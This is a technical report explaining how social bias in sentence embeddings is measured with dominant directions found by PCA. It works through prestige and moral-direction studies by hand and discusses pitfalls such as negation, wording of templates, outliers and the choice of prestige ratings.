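# Detecting social bias in sentence embeddings with dominant directions and projections

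## Sentence embeddings, directions and the idea of a bias scale

A sentence encoder is a model that turns text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector for a whole sentence is called its sentence embedding. Search tools and text classifiers compare embeddings instead of the texts themselves. Encoders learn from large amounts of human writing, so their vectors also contain associations between groups of people and things such as wealth, competence or status. Researchers look for these associations in several ways, one of which uses directions in the embedding space.

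To build a bias scale, a researcher encodes many short sentences that differ only in one slot, such as the name of a job, and computes the direction along which the vectors differ most. If prestigious jobs lie at one end and low-prestige jobs at the other, the direction can serve as a scale. The researcher then checks where sentences about something else fall on it. Libovický (2023) did this with 60 jobs and 40 European countries in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, adapting a procedure that Patrick Schramowski and colleagues had used to find a "moral direction" among English verb phrases.

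### From a sentence to a vector

Most encoders start from a language model, a neural network trained to predict words from the words around them. This training captures some of what words mean because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of *ongchoi*. A reader who has never met the word, but sees it described as sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach is, will guess that it is a leafy green. Stereotypes enter the vectors in the same way when texts keep mentioning one group of people next to words for poverty or crime.

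A language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, produces one vector for every word or piece of a word in a sentence. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. A sentence encoder has to pool these vectors into one. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tests three ways to do this: using the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence, taking the largest value in each position across the vectors, and averaging the vectors. It uses the average by default.

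Pooling alone works badly. Reimers and Gurevych used benchmarks to test whether the closeness of sentence vectors ranked pairs of sentences in the same order as people's ratings of how close they are in meaning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81 and the start marker's vector scored 29.19. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 61.32.

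Reimers and Gurevych trained the network further on about a million pairs of sentences, each labelled for whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They ran both sentences through the same network, had a small classifier predict the label from the two vectors and the difference between them, and adjusted the network to reduce the errors. This raised agreement with the human ratings to 74.89 for a model of the same size.

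Later encoders are mostly trained for closeness directly, through contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. In the supervised version of *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), a sentence and one that it implies form a matching pair, while a contradiction serves as a sentence to push away. Contrastive training has remained in use since BERT. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which presents a Persian search model, lists several projects that use it to turn text-generating language models into encoders. *Neurograf v1* (2026) does the same for Romanian with about 1.2 million text pairs, averaging the word vectors and scaling the result to length 1. It also warns that a model can rely on shared vocabulary and names in such pairs as well as shared meaning. Two embeddings may therefore be close partly because the sentences use the same words, which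 is one reason to phrase a prompt in several ways.

### Dot products, projections and the dominant direction

The arithmetic is the same in two dimensions as in 768, so small examples will do.

The **dot product** of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 5 for both of these. Long vectors can have a large dot product even when they point in different directions. **Cosine similarity** removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, which gives 24 / (5×5) = 0.96 here. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0.

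A **unit vector** has length 1. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction. **Projection** of a vector onto that direction means taking its dot product with the unit vector. For (4, 3), the result is 4×0.6 + 3×0.8 = 4.8. This is the distance from the origin to the point where a perpendicular from (4, 3) meets the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8).

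**Centring** a set of vectors means subtracting their average from each one. The table gives an example with invented vectors for four jobs. Their average is (10, 10), and the centred vectors are then projected onto (0.6, 0.8).

| Job | Vector | After centring | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | (16, 18) | (6, 8) | 10 |
| cleaner | (4, 2) | (−6, −8) | −10 |
| farmer | (6, 13) | (−4, 3) | 0 |
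| clerk | (14, 7) | (4, −3) | 0 |

The cosine between surgeon and cleaner is 0.93 before centring and −1 after. Prompts in this kind of test share nearly all their words, so their embeddings have a large irrelevant component in common, which centring removes. The table also shows that projection loses some differences between embeddings, since farmer and clerk have the same score although their vectors lie 10 units apart.

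The direction (0.6, 0.8) was chosen because these four vectors vary most along it. **Principal component analysis** (PCA) finds this direction. The first principal component is the unit vector m that maximises the variance of m·(x − mean), where x runs over the vectors in the set. The vector m must have unit length because otherwise making it longer would raise the variance without limit. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that m is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue, and that this eigenvalue is the variance along m.

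In the example, the squared distances of the four jobs from their average add up to 250, and the squared scores along m add up to 200, so m captures 80% of the variance. No direction captures more. The horizontal axis would capture 42% and the vertical axis 58%. The vector −m also captures 80%, but it would put the surgeon at −10 and the cleaner at 10, so the sign of a dominant direction has no meaning until someone chooses it.

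PCA uses no labels, so it cannot name a component either. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounted for 78.8% of the variation, and all nine measurements had weights of the same sign. After looking at these weights, they interpreted the component as overall size. Likewise, the calculation for the four jobs does not produce the label "prestige", and a researcher might also interpret the scores as income or years of schooling.

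### Ten pairs of words

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, were among the first to use a direction as a scale for bias. They worked mainly with word embeddings learned from Google News, which represent each word as one fixed vector of 300 numbers. Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* gives a direction that runs roughly from male to female. The direction is only approximate because a word like *man* has uses that have little to do with men ("oh man!"), and different pairs give somewhat different directions.

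So they combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the principal components of the differences. One component explained most of the variance. For ten random vectors, by contrast, the share of variance explained fell gradually from one component to the next.

Their centring differs from the version in the table. The algorithm subtracts from each word the average of its own pair, which leaves *she* and *he* at equal distances on either side of zero. If they had instead subtracted one overall average from the ten differences, they would have removed the common part they wanted to keep.

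Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the scale. They placed occupations along the plain she–he direction, rather than the ten-pair component, and had ten crowd workers in the United States judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards *she*, and maestro, skipper and protege furthest towards *he*. The rank correlation between the workers' judgements and the positions on the scale was 0.51. The paper calls this strong, but moderate would be fairer, since much of the ordering evidently comes from something other than the stereotypes the workers had in mind. The ordering was fairly stable across embeddings, with a correlation of 0.81 between this one and a second trained on web pages with a different algorithm.

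To check the word pairs, the researchers had workers list words that they considered female or male, some by definition (*waitress*) and some by stereotype (*sewing*), and kept the 100 most frequent of each kind. They then assigned each word to whichever word in a pair was closer to it. This gave the right gender for 75% to 93% of the words, depending on the pair and the list, compared with 50% for guessing. They also automatically generated 150 analogies to she–he. At least five of ten judges found 72 of them appropriate, such as queen–king, and at least five found 29 stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry.

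Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the ten-pair component was 0.08. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only slightly towards either gender, and the striking examples come from the ends of the list.

Tests on sentence embeddings adopted the idea of a scale but often dropped the word pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked pairs of words that differ in gender, so they knew in advance what their direction was supposed to measure. When researchers run PCA on a set of jobs or countries, they have to work out afterwards what the resulting direction measures.

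### What counts as social bias

In this report, social bias means a systematic link in the vectors between a group of people and a property that people value or stereotype, such as prestige or competence. A link that appears for only one prompt or one country is not systematic. Links that hold by definition do not count either. Bolukbasi and colleagues also exempt words like *brother*, which should lie closer to *man* than to *woman*, but not *nurse*, whose definition does not specify a gender.

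An accurate statistical association is not in itself a bias under the narrower definition. If the vectors of countries correlate with their GDP, they reflect a fact about economies, though Libovický calls this pattern a bias too. It would become a bias in the narrower sense if the vectors also associated the people of poorer countries with low standing, for instance by placing them near low-prestige jobs.

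Stereotypes often follow real differences, so the two can be hard to separate. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) measured how much closer each occupation lay to words for women than to words for men, and compared the result with census figures. Women's share of an occupation accounted for 46% of the variance in this measure, and occupations with an even split were almost equally close to both sets of words, which is consistent with the embeddings reflecting real employment. But for the occupations that also had stereotype ratings, supplied by Bolukbasi's group, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variance and women's share for 41%. When Garg and colleagues put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significant.

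So the embeddings followed people's beliefs about occupations more closely than who actually works in them. The raters were American crowd workers, who may not represent the country, and the real figures surely shaped their beliefs in part. Still, the comparison shows that telling a stereotype from a fact requires data on both people's beliefs and the real figures. A correlation with census or GDP figures alone can't establish which one the embeddings reflect.

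Harm also requires a system that acts on the vectors, such as a hiring search that ranks women's documents lower for programming jobs.

The test itself has five steps:

1. Write several templates, which are fixed sentences with one slot, such as "They come from [COUNTRY]", and fill the slot with each item in turn.
2. Encode every sentence and average the embeddings of each item over the templates, which gives one item vector per country or job.
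3. Centre the item vectors and compute their dominant direction with PCA.
4. Name the direction by correlating the projection scores with known properties of the items, such as GDP or job prestige.
5. Project item vectors from another kind of prompt onto the direction and see whether social groups end up in different places.

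## Choosing the encoder and writing the prompts

In the first two steps of the test, the researcher chooses the sentences, the items to put into them and the encoder. PCA returns a direction for any set of vectors, so a bad choice can produce a direction that represents something other than what the researcher intended, without causing an error.

### The prompts in Libovický's study

Libovický wrote three sets of templates. Thirteen templates concern where people come from, such as "They were born in [COUNTRY]" and "They hail from [COUNTRY]". Seven concern the prestige of a country ("People from [COUNTRY] are highly esteemed") and seven the prestige of a job ("Working as [JOB] is seen as a symbol of success"). The first set shows how an encoder separates countries when the sentence doesn't mention prestige. The other two sets share most of their wording, so it is more reasonable to put countries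 and jobs on one scale in the last step.

The templates within a set are only roughly synonymous, although they are supposed to be fully so. For example, a citizen of a country may have been born elsewhere. One template, "Their homeland in [COUNTRY]", has no verb, presumably because of a typo.

Libovický describes the countries as the 40 European ones at least as large as Luxembourg, but the list in his appendix has 42 names, including Malta, which is smaller. He took the job titles from a 2012 US survey, leaving out repetitions and positions specific to the United States. He chose 30 high-prestige titles, including surgeon, lawyer, priest and fashion model, and 30 low-prestige ones, including janitor, bartender, ditch digger and hotel chambermaid. With 42 countries, this makes 1,260 English sentences.

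Libovický then machine-translated every sentence into 12 more languages: Czech, Bulgarian, Russian, German, Greek, Finnish, Hungarian, Romanian, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. He filled the slots before translating. This matters in a language like Finnish, where "from Germany" is a single word, *Saksasta*, and pasting the plain name *Saksa* into a translated template would be ungrammatical. But a translation system may word the rest of the sentence differently for different items, in which case the template is no longer fixed.

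### What averaging over templates removes

Each item goes through several templates because a single sentence contains a lot besides the item. The embedding of item i in template t can be written as a sum of four parts:

x(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + c(i,t) + e(i,t)

The item part a(i) is what the item contributes in every template. The template part b(t) is what the template contributes whatever the item is, including everything that all the sentences have in common. The interaction c(i,t) is what a particular combination of item and template adds. For instance, an encoder might place "They hail from Iceland" a little closer to sentences about the weather, but not "They hail from Greece" or "They were born in Iceland". The last part, e(i,t), is noise. Encoders normally produce the same vector for the same sentence, so noise here means accidents such as a mistranslation. With only one sentence per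 combination, a researcher can't tell noise apart from the interaction.

This invented example represents each sentence with one number instead of a vector. The item parts are 3 for surgeon and −3 for janitor, the template parts are 10 and 20, the interactions are 1 or −1, and there is no noise.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 3 + 10 + 1 = 14 | 3 + 20 − 1 = 22 | 18 | 3 |
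| janitor | −3 + 10 − 1 = 6 | −3 + 20 + 1 = 18 | 12 | −3 |

The gap between the two jobs is 8 in the first template and 4 in the second. Averaging the two gaps gives 6, the true difference between the item parts. The average template part, 15, is the same for both jobs, so centring removes it completely.

This only works if every item appears in every template. If the researcher had lost two sentences and compared surgeon in template 2 with janitor in template 1, the gap would have been 16, most of it due to the templates. A translation system that rewords a template for some jobs but not others causes a milder version of the same problem.

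Averaging over templates does not remove the interactions completely, although they happen to cancel in the table. If the interactions are independent from one template to the next, averaging over T templates divides their typical size by the square root of T, which leaves 38% of it with seven templates and 28% with thirteen. But synonymous templates share words, so their interactions will be correlated. If the interactions of any two templates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over seven templates leaves about 76%, and adding more templates cannot reduce this below 71%.

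Some of what remains is the effect the prompts were written to bring out, such as any shift that the sentences about surgeons share across every template that mentions prestige. The item vector includes both this shift and a(i), and the calculation does not separate them.

The item part also reflects features unrelated to prestige, such as the length and vocabulary of the title, and averaging over templates does not remove them because they are present in every template. In Libovický's lists, 14 of the 30 high-prestige titles are a single word (surgeon, dentist, author), compared with 4 of the 30 low-prestige ones. The low-prestige list has long entries like "a cattle killer in a slaughtering plant", and five of its titles contain the word "operator", compared with one on the high-prestige list. A direction that partly measured title length or vocabulary would therefore also separate the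 two lists to some extent. A researcher can check for an effect of length by correlating the projection scores with the number of words in each title.

### The encoder decides whether the test works

Libovický compared four multilingual encoders, which differ in size and in how they learned to represent sentences.

| Encoder | Parameters | How it learned sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet | 278 million | By imitating an English encoder trained on paraphrases, using sentences paired with their translations |
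| Distilled mUSE | 135 million | By imitating a larger model, the Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder |
| LaBSE | 471 million | By placing translations of a sentence close together, and by predicting masked words |
| XLM-R-NLI | 278 million | From labelled sentence pairs, like Sentence-BERT, without paired translations |

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. The last encoder comes from *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), which Libovický co-wrote. Its sentence training used pairs in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, which include only three of the 13 languages in the country study.

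Hämmerl and colleagues also measured how much this kind of training matters. They started from the moral direction test in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), which puts verbs into ten question templates such as "Should I [verb]?". They translated the prompts, ran the test in five languages and correlated the scores with yes-or-no answers to moral questions from 234 people recruited online. They did this first with plain language models, averaging the word vectors of each sentence, and then with models they had trained further on labelled sentence pairs.

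| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, averaged | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, averaged | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| One model per language, averaged | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, tuned on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| One model per language, tuned | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

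The correlations range from −0.30 to 0.70 without tuning, with most close to zero, and from 0.74 to 0.86 with it. Both rows use the same prompts and the same network, XLM-R, a language model trained on web text in about 100 languages. Tuning it on all five languages took around three hours on one graphics processor. Someone who had tried only the averaged version of XLM-R might have concluded that its vectors contain almost nothing about right and wrong.

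It's less clear whether the tuning reveals associations that the language model already had or adds new ones from the sentence pairs. Hämmerl and colleagues tuned the model lightly to change it as little as possible, but their experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities. A bias score therefore describes the tuned encoder and not necessarily the language model underneath it. Results can also vary between sentence encoders. Schramowski and colleagues found one clear direction with a BERT-based encoder but not with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

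Training on paired translations also makes a model's results more similar across languages, whether or not their speakers agree. In the XLM-R model that Hämmerl and colleagues tuned without such pairs, the moral scores in any two languages correlated at 0.78 to 0.95. In an existing version of XLM-R that had learned from paired translations, they correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, which is higher than any of the models' correlations with people's judgments. Multilingual MPNet and LaBSE both learned from paired translations, so the same result in 13 languages from either model is much weaker evidence than 13 separate findings would be.

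### Single words and negation

A tuned encoder can still respond to a single word more than to the sentence around it. Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles together with their translations, which ought to get about the same score, and looked at the pairs that differed most. These are some of the scores from the tuned XLM-R, on a scale where −1 is roughly very bad and 1 very good:

| Original | Score | English | Score |
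|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift. (German) | 0.65 | Pure poison. | −0.69 |
| Ich erwürg dich! (German) | 0.90 | I'll strangle you! | −0.62 |
| Verräter wie Sie! (German) | −0.39 | Traitors like you! | 0.72 |
| Jste vrah! (Czech) | 0.38 | You're a murderer! | −0.77 |

The German word *Gift* means poison but looks like the English "gift". "Traitors like you!" probably gets a high score because "like you" usually appears in friendly sentences. For the Czech word for murderer, *vrah*, Hämmerl and colleagues suggest a confusion with the Russian word for doctor, but they had no explanation for the strangling example. They picked these examples from the 500 largest differences in each comparison, so the table shows which kinds of error occur, not how common they are.

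Country names and job titles contain cues like this too. "Great Britain" includes a word of praise, "Turkey" is also a bird, and "cattle killer" would probably score badly on a moral scale for reasons unrelated to the job's standing. These cues are in the items, so averaging over templates doesn't remove them. The remedy is to paraphrase the items as well as the templates, for example by replacing "Great Britain" with "the United Kingdom" and "cattle killer" with "slaughterhouse worker".

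Negation causes more systematic trouble. Before running a questionnaire of moral statements through their encoders, Hämmerl and colleagues removed negations by hand. For example, they changed "It can never be right to kill a human being" to "It can be right to kill a human being" and reversed the sign of the score. They also had to reword statements whose negative vocabulary pulled the score down. Even the uncontroversial statement "It is better to do good than to do bad" received scores from −0.55 to slightly positive.

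Other encoders have the same weakness. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used English encoder based on MPNet. The sentence "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA with a near-paraphrase and with its negation. The negation was closer to the headline in eight of nine encoders and tied with the paraphrase in the ninth. But among sentence pairs that people had rated as almost equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated one level lower, as roughly equivalent, this fell to about half.

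Further training can partly fix this. Truong and colleagues trained their encoder to place sentences far from their negated versions. Its score on a search test that depends on negation rose from 8% to 41% (guessing gives 25%), while its average on general benchmarks fell from 58.8 to 57.1.

For a bias scale, this means that "Being from Moldova is considered prestigious" and its negation may have nearly the same embedding. The embedding would then mostly reflect that the sentence is about prestige, rather than whether it affirms or denies it. This would fit Libovický's country results, where prompts about prestige and plain prompts about origin gave almost the same correlations with GDP.

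### Checks on the prompts

The easiest check is to drop one template at a time. With seven templates, the researcher computes the item vectors and the direction seven times, leaving out a different template each time, and correlates the resulting scores with those from the full set. PCA may flip the direction's sign between runs, so the signs need to be matched before the scores are correlated. If leaving out one template changes the order of the items a lot, that template interacts strongly with the items. A template like "Their homeland in [COUNTRY]" is an obvious candidate.

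Dropping templates can't reveal a problem that they all share, such as the word "prestigious". To find one, the researcher has to write new templates in different words ("People look up to anyone who works as [JOB]") and check whether the items keep their order. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded seven templates from a published test of gender bias in sentiment classifiers, keeping the content the same. Of the 40 new versions, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original.

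The effect was larger in a test with a model that fills in missing words. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. These tests did not use sentence embeddings, and they measured each template separately. Averaging over templates is meant to reduce the influence of any single wording, but the results for seven similar templates may still shift together.

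Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on newer systems in *Seeing Is Locating*, a study of geographic bias in models that output probabilities for a fixed list of answers. They tested whether the models were tuned to the wording of the published prompts and found little sign of it.

In a multilingual study, the translations need checking as well. One way is to translate them back into English with a different system and look for sentences where the item or the meaning has changed. It also helps to line up all translations of one template and see whether they differ anywhere outside the slot. In the subtitle data of Hämmerl and colleagues, the pairs with the most extreme differences before filtering were mostly mistranslated or misaligned. For German and English in XLM-R, the correlation between translation quality and the difference in moral score was −0.28 before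 they filtered out bad translations and −0.10 afterward. Without the filter, some translation errors would have looked like cultural differences.

Finally, the researcher can negate every template ("Working as [JOB] is not seen as a symbol of success") and project the new item vectors onto the original direction. To centre the new vectors, the researcher should subtract the average of the original set. Negation changes the template part, which moves all the items together, and subtracting the average of the negated set would hide this movement.

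If all the jobs then move towards the low-prestige end, the direction responds to what the sentences state. If they stay where they were, the scores reflect only what the encoder associates with each job in sentences about prestige. Such scores are still useful for studying stereotypes, but they don't show whether the encoder represents the sentences as true. The findings on negation make the second outcome more likely.

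### American ratings for European jobs

Libovický's job lists are based on Smith and Son's *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (2014). In that survey, 1,001 American adults sorted cards with job titles into nine boxes, from lowest to highest social standing. Each person rated 90 of the 860 titles. Everyone rated the same 20, and each of the other 840 went to only one of 12 groups of 74 to 96 people. Lawyers averaged 6.4, priests 6.3, policemen 6.0, journalists 5.5, fashion models 5.3, hotel chambermaids 2.8 and ditch diggers 2.7.

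Opinion in Europe can be very different. In a Czech survey of 25 occupations, Tuček (2025) reported 38 points for journalists, 40 for priests and 71 for elementary school teachers. Only members of parliament scored lower than journalists. In 2019, Tuček had found priests next to cleaners near the bottom of the list. Libovický's study includes Czech and has both priest and journalist on its high-prestige list. An encoder that placed these two jobs at the low end in Czech would match Czech opinion but lose two of its 60 points for accuracy.

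Tuček also found in the 2025 survey that the ratings split into three independent dimensions, for non-manual jobs, manual jobs and jobs that are essential to society. If Czech texts reflect this, no single direction in a Czech embedding space will capture prestige very well.

On the other hand, the broad order of occupations is probably similar across much of Europe. Oesch, Lipps and colleagues (2025) ranked occupations by earnings in Britain, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States over several decades, and the rankings from different countries and decades correlated at 0.81. But earnings are not the same as prestige (priests, for example, have more prestige than their earnings suggest), and all five countries are Western, while much of Libovický's study compares Eastern and Western Europe. Libovický accepts the American ratings because he assumes that European countries are about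 equally distant from the United States culturally. Even if they are, this would only make the errors similar in size across languages.

A few wrong labels do limited damage because PCA never uses the ratings. The ratings determine only which jobs are in the set and how the researcher grades the result, so the errors lower the accuracy by a few points and don't change the direction. The choice of jobs probably matters more. The two lists leave out jobs from the middle of the American scale, such as electrician (5.2), plumber (4.7) and baker (4.6), and telling surgeons from ditch diggers is much easier than putting these middle jobs in order. A stricter test would include them and use ratings from the countries where people speak each language.

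## Computing the dominant direction

The third step of the test is to compute the dominant direction of the item vectors, which takes a fraction of a second. The result depends heavily on which items are in the set, and one unusual item can change it substantially.

### The calculation by hand

This example shows every step using four jobs with invented two-dimensional vectors: surgeon (3, 1), judge (2, 2), cleaner (−2, −1) and porter (−3, −2).

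1. Stack the item vectors as the rows of a table X. Here X has four rows and two columns. For 60 jobs and an encoder with 768 numbers per vector, it would have 60 rows and 768 columns.
2. Centre the table by subtracting each column's average from the column. Both averages are 0 here, so nothing changes.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n, where n is the number of items. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column, here (9 + 4 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 6.5 and (1 + 4 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. The other two entries hold the covariance of the columns, (3 + 4 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 3.75.
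4. Find the eigenvectors, the unit vectors m for which Cm = λm. The eigenvalues λ solve λ² − 9λ + 2.1875 = 0, where 9 is 6.5 + 2.5 and 2.1875 is 6.5 × 2.5 − 3.75². The solutions are 8.75 and 0.25. For 8.75, the second entry of m has to be 0.6 times the first, so m points along (5, 3). Dividing by the length, 5.83, gives (0.857, 0.514).
5. Take the dot product of each centred vector with m. The surgeon scores 3.09, the judge 2.74, the cleaner −2.23 and the porter −3.60.

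The variance along m is 8.75 out of a total of 9, so the explained variance is 97%. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n in the third step. This makes both eigenvalues larger but changes neither the direction nor the percentage.

Real data have many more components. Sixty centred vectors can vary in at most 59 independent directions, so if the variance were spread evenly across all 59, each component would explain about 1.7% of it.

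### What one outlier does

Suppose the researcher adds a fifth job, which lies at (0, 10), perhaps because its title contains a strange word. The average moves to (0, 2). The variances become 5.2 and 18, the covariance becomes 3, and the first eigenvector turns by 46 degrees to about (0.22, 0.98).

| Job | Vector | Score without the outlier | Score with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | (3, 1) | 3.09 | −0.32 |
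| judge | (2, 2) | 2.74 | 0.43 |
| cleaner | (−2, −1) | −2.23 | −3.36 |
| porter | (−3, −2) | −3.60 | −4.56 |
| outlier | (0, 10) | | 7.81 |

The surgeon and the judge have swapped places, and the dominant direction now mainly separates the outlier from everything else. PCA is sensitive to outliers because variance depends on squared distances, so an item twice as far from the average counts four times as much.

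The usual summary figures wouldn't reveal the problem, because the explained variance is still 80% and both high-prestige jobs still score above both low-prestige ones. A more useful check is to divide each item's squared score by the sum of all the squared scores. By this measure, the outlier accounts for 65% of the variance along the new direction, while an equal share would be 20%.

### The moral direction

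The best-known use of this procedure on sentence embeddings is the moral direction. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues first scored actions without PCA. They encoded a question such as "Should I kill people?" along with a positive and a negative answer, and measured which answer was closer to the question. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), they proposed a direction as an alternative, following Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on gender.

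Gender has ready-made word pairs, but it is hard to say what the opposite of an action like "steal" is. The dominant direction was therefore computed by running PCA on the embeddings of the actions themselves.

In their full study, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022, Schramowski and colleagues ran PCA on verbs in their ten question templates. The methods section gives 54 verbs, but the list in the supplement has 64. The first 24 are mostly kind or pleasant (smile, hug, thank), the next 24 are harmful (murder, slander, pollute), and the last 16 are more mixed, including eat, travel, steal and lie. With Sentence-BERT, the first component explained 25.64% of the variance. They found no single clear direction in the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older model from Google, where the first component explained 12.11% and the second 7.86%.

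The researchers then compared the model's scores with people's answers to 117 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 23 contained a bare verb ("Should I kill?") and 82 added a context ("Should I kill time?"). The other 12 used "be", "become" and "have", which mean little on their own. In the first user study, 29 students in Darmstadt answered the questions, and adding a context changed their answers significantly. In the second, 234 people from ten countries answered them online. The researchers rescaled the share of "yes" answers to run from −1 to 1, and divided the model's scores by the largest absolute score, which was for "killing people".

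| Action | Moral direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online answers at 0.79. The direction comes from verbs without context, so it is impressive that it gives "killing time" a score with the correct sign. It does much worse on "eating meat". Nearly all the questions use verbs from the set of 64, so the correlations show that the direction extends to new contexts but provide little evidence that it extends to new verbs.

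Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to choose the morally better statement in each of 966 pairs, and the choice was correct 84% of the time. They also used it to filter GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, by removing possible next words that would give the text a negative score. To test the filter, they had the model write ten continuations for each of a set of prompts that were already toxic. At least one continuation was toxic for 71% of the prompts without the filter and for 31% with it.

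### Is a quarter of the variance enough?

Schramowski and colleagues write that the first component explained "the majority of variance (25.64%)". This is not a majority, since nearly three quarters of the variance between the verbs lies in other directions. They concede that the figure could look low, but argue that this component contains the essential information for rating actions.

They could be right, because a component can separate two groups well while explaining little of the total variance. For example, two equally large groups of verbs might have averages 3 units on either side of zero along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group in that direction and in 29 others. The variance along the first direction is 9 + 1 = 10 and the total is 39, so the first component explains only 25.6%. Yet the group averages are six within-group standard deviations apart, so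 the groups hardly overlap. Adding more directions of irrelevant variation would lower the percentage without bringing the groups closer together.

The correlations with people's answers are therefore better evidence than the percentage. The second and third components correlated with these answers at only 0.03 and −0.01, so the moral information is not spread evenly across the top components.

The supplement also describes a test in which the researchers drew three random sets of 64 from the 1,000 most common English verbs and repeated the procedure.

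| Verbs | Explained variance of the first component | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen set | 25.64% | 0.78 |
| Random set 1 | 14.59% | 0.64 |
| Random set 2 | 15.48% | 0.60 |
| Random set 3 | 14.11% | −0.01 |

The random sets give a baseline for the share of variance that the first component explains. That share is 25.64% for the chosen verbs and 14% to 15% for ordinary verbs in the same templates. The difference of about 11 points is real, but smaller than one would assume from 25.64% alone. Pure noise would be too low a baseline, because the first component of 64 noise vectors with 1,024 numbers each, the size that this version of BERT produces, would explain only 2% to 3%.

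The random sets also show that the percentage of variance a direction explains is weak evidence of what the direction means. Sets 1 and 3 differ by half a percentage point in explained variance, but one direction correlates with moral judgments at 0.64 and the other does not correlate with them.

The moral direction is therefore the main direction among verbs that the researchers picked to differ morally, which is not necessarily the main direction of the encoder. PCA used no labels, but the researchers used their knowledge of right and wrong when they put 24 harmful verbs into the list. Libovický's job lists also have a contrast built in, since they include only jobs from the two ends of the scale. His country list does not build in the contrast between East and West in this way, because it includes nearly every country in Europe. His paper calls his directions the most prominent dimensions,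 which is true of any first component. It does not report how much variance they explain, so readers can't tell whether it is 15% or 60%.

### Items, pairs or group means

PCA on item vectors is one of several ways to get a direction. If the researcher already knows which jobs have high prestige, the simplest alternative is to average the vectors of the high-prestige and low-prestige jobs separately and subtract one average from the other. If the items come in matched pairs like *she* and *he*, the researcher can run PCA on the differences within pairs.

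The four jobs show how these methods are related. The high-prestige jobs average (2.5, 1.5) and the low-prestige ones (−2.5, −1.5), so the difference δ is (5, 3), which points in exactly the same direction as the first component. For two groups of equal size, the covariance matrix is

C = W + ¼ δδᵀ

where W is the covariance within the groups. In the example, the second part adds ¼ × (25 + 9) = 8.5 to the variance along δ, and W adds 0.25 in every direction, which gives the eigenvalues 8.75 and 0.25. PCA finds the difference between the groups because 8.5 is much larger than any other source of variation. If the titles also differed greatly in length, and this spread the vectors out even more, the first component would follow length instead.

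Centring needs more care with pair differences. Pairing surgeon with cleaner and judge with porter gives the differences (5, 2) and (5, 4). Standard PCA subtracts their average, (5, 3), which removes the 5 they share and leaves only (0, −1) and (0, 1).

| Method | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| PCA of the item vectors | (0.857, 0.514) |
| Difference of group means | (0.857, 0.514) |
| PCA of pairs, each centred on its own midpoint | (0.851, 0.526) |
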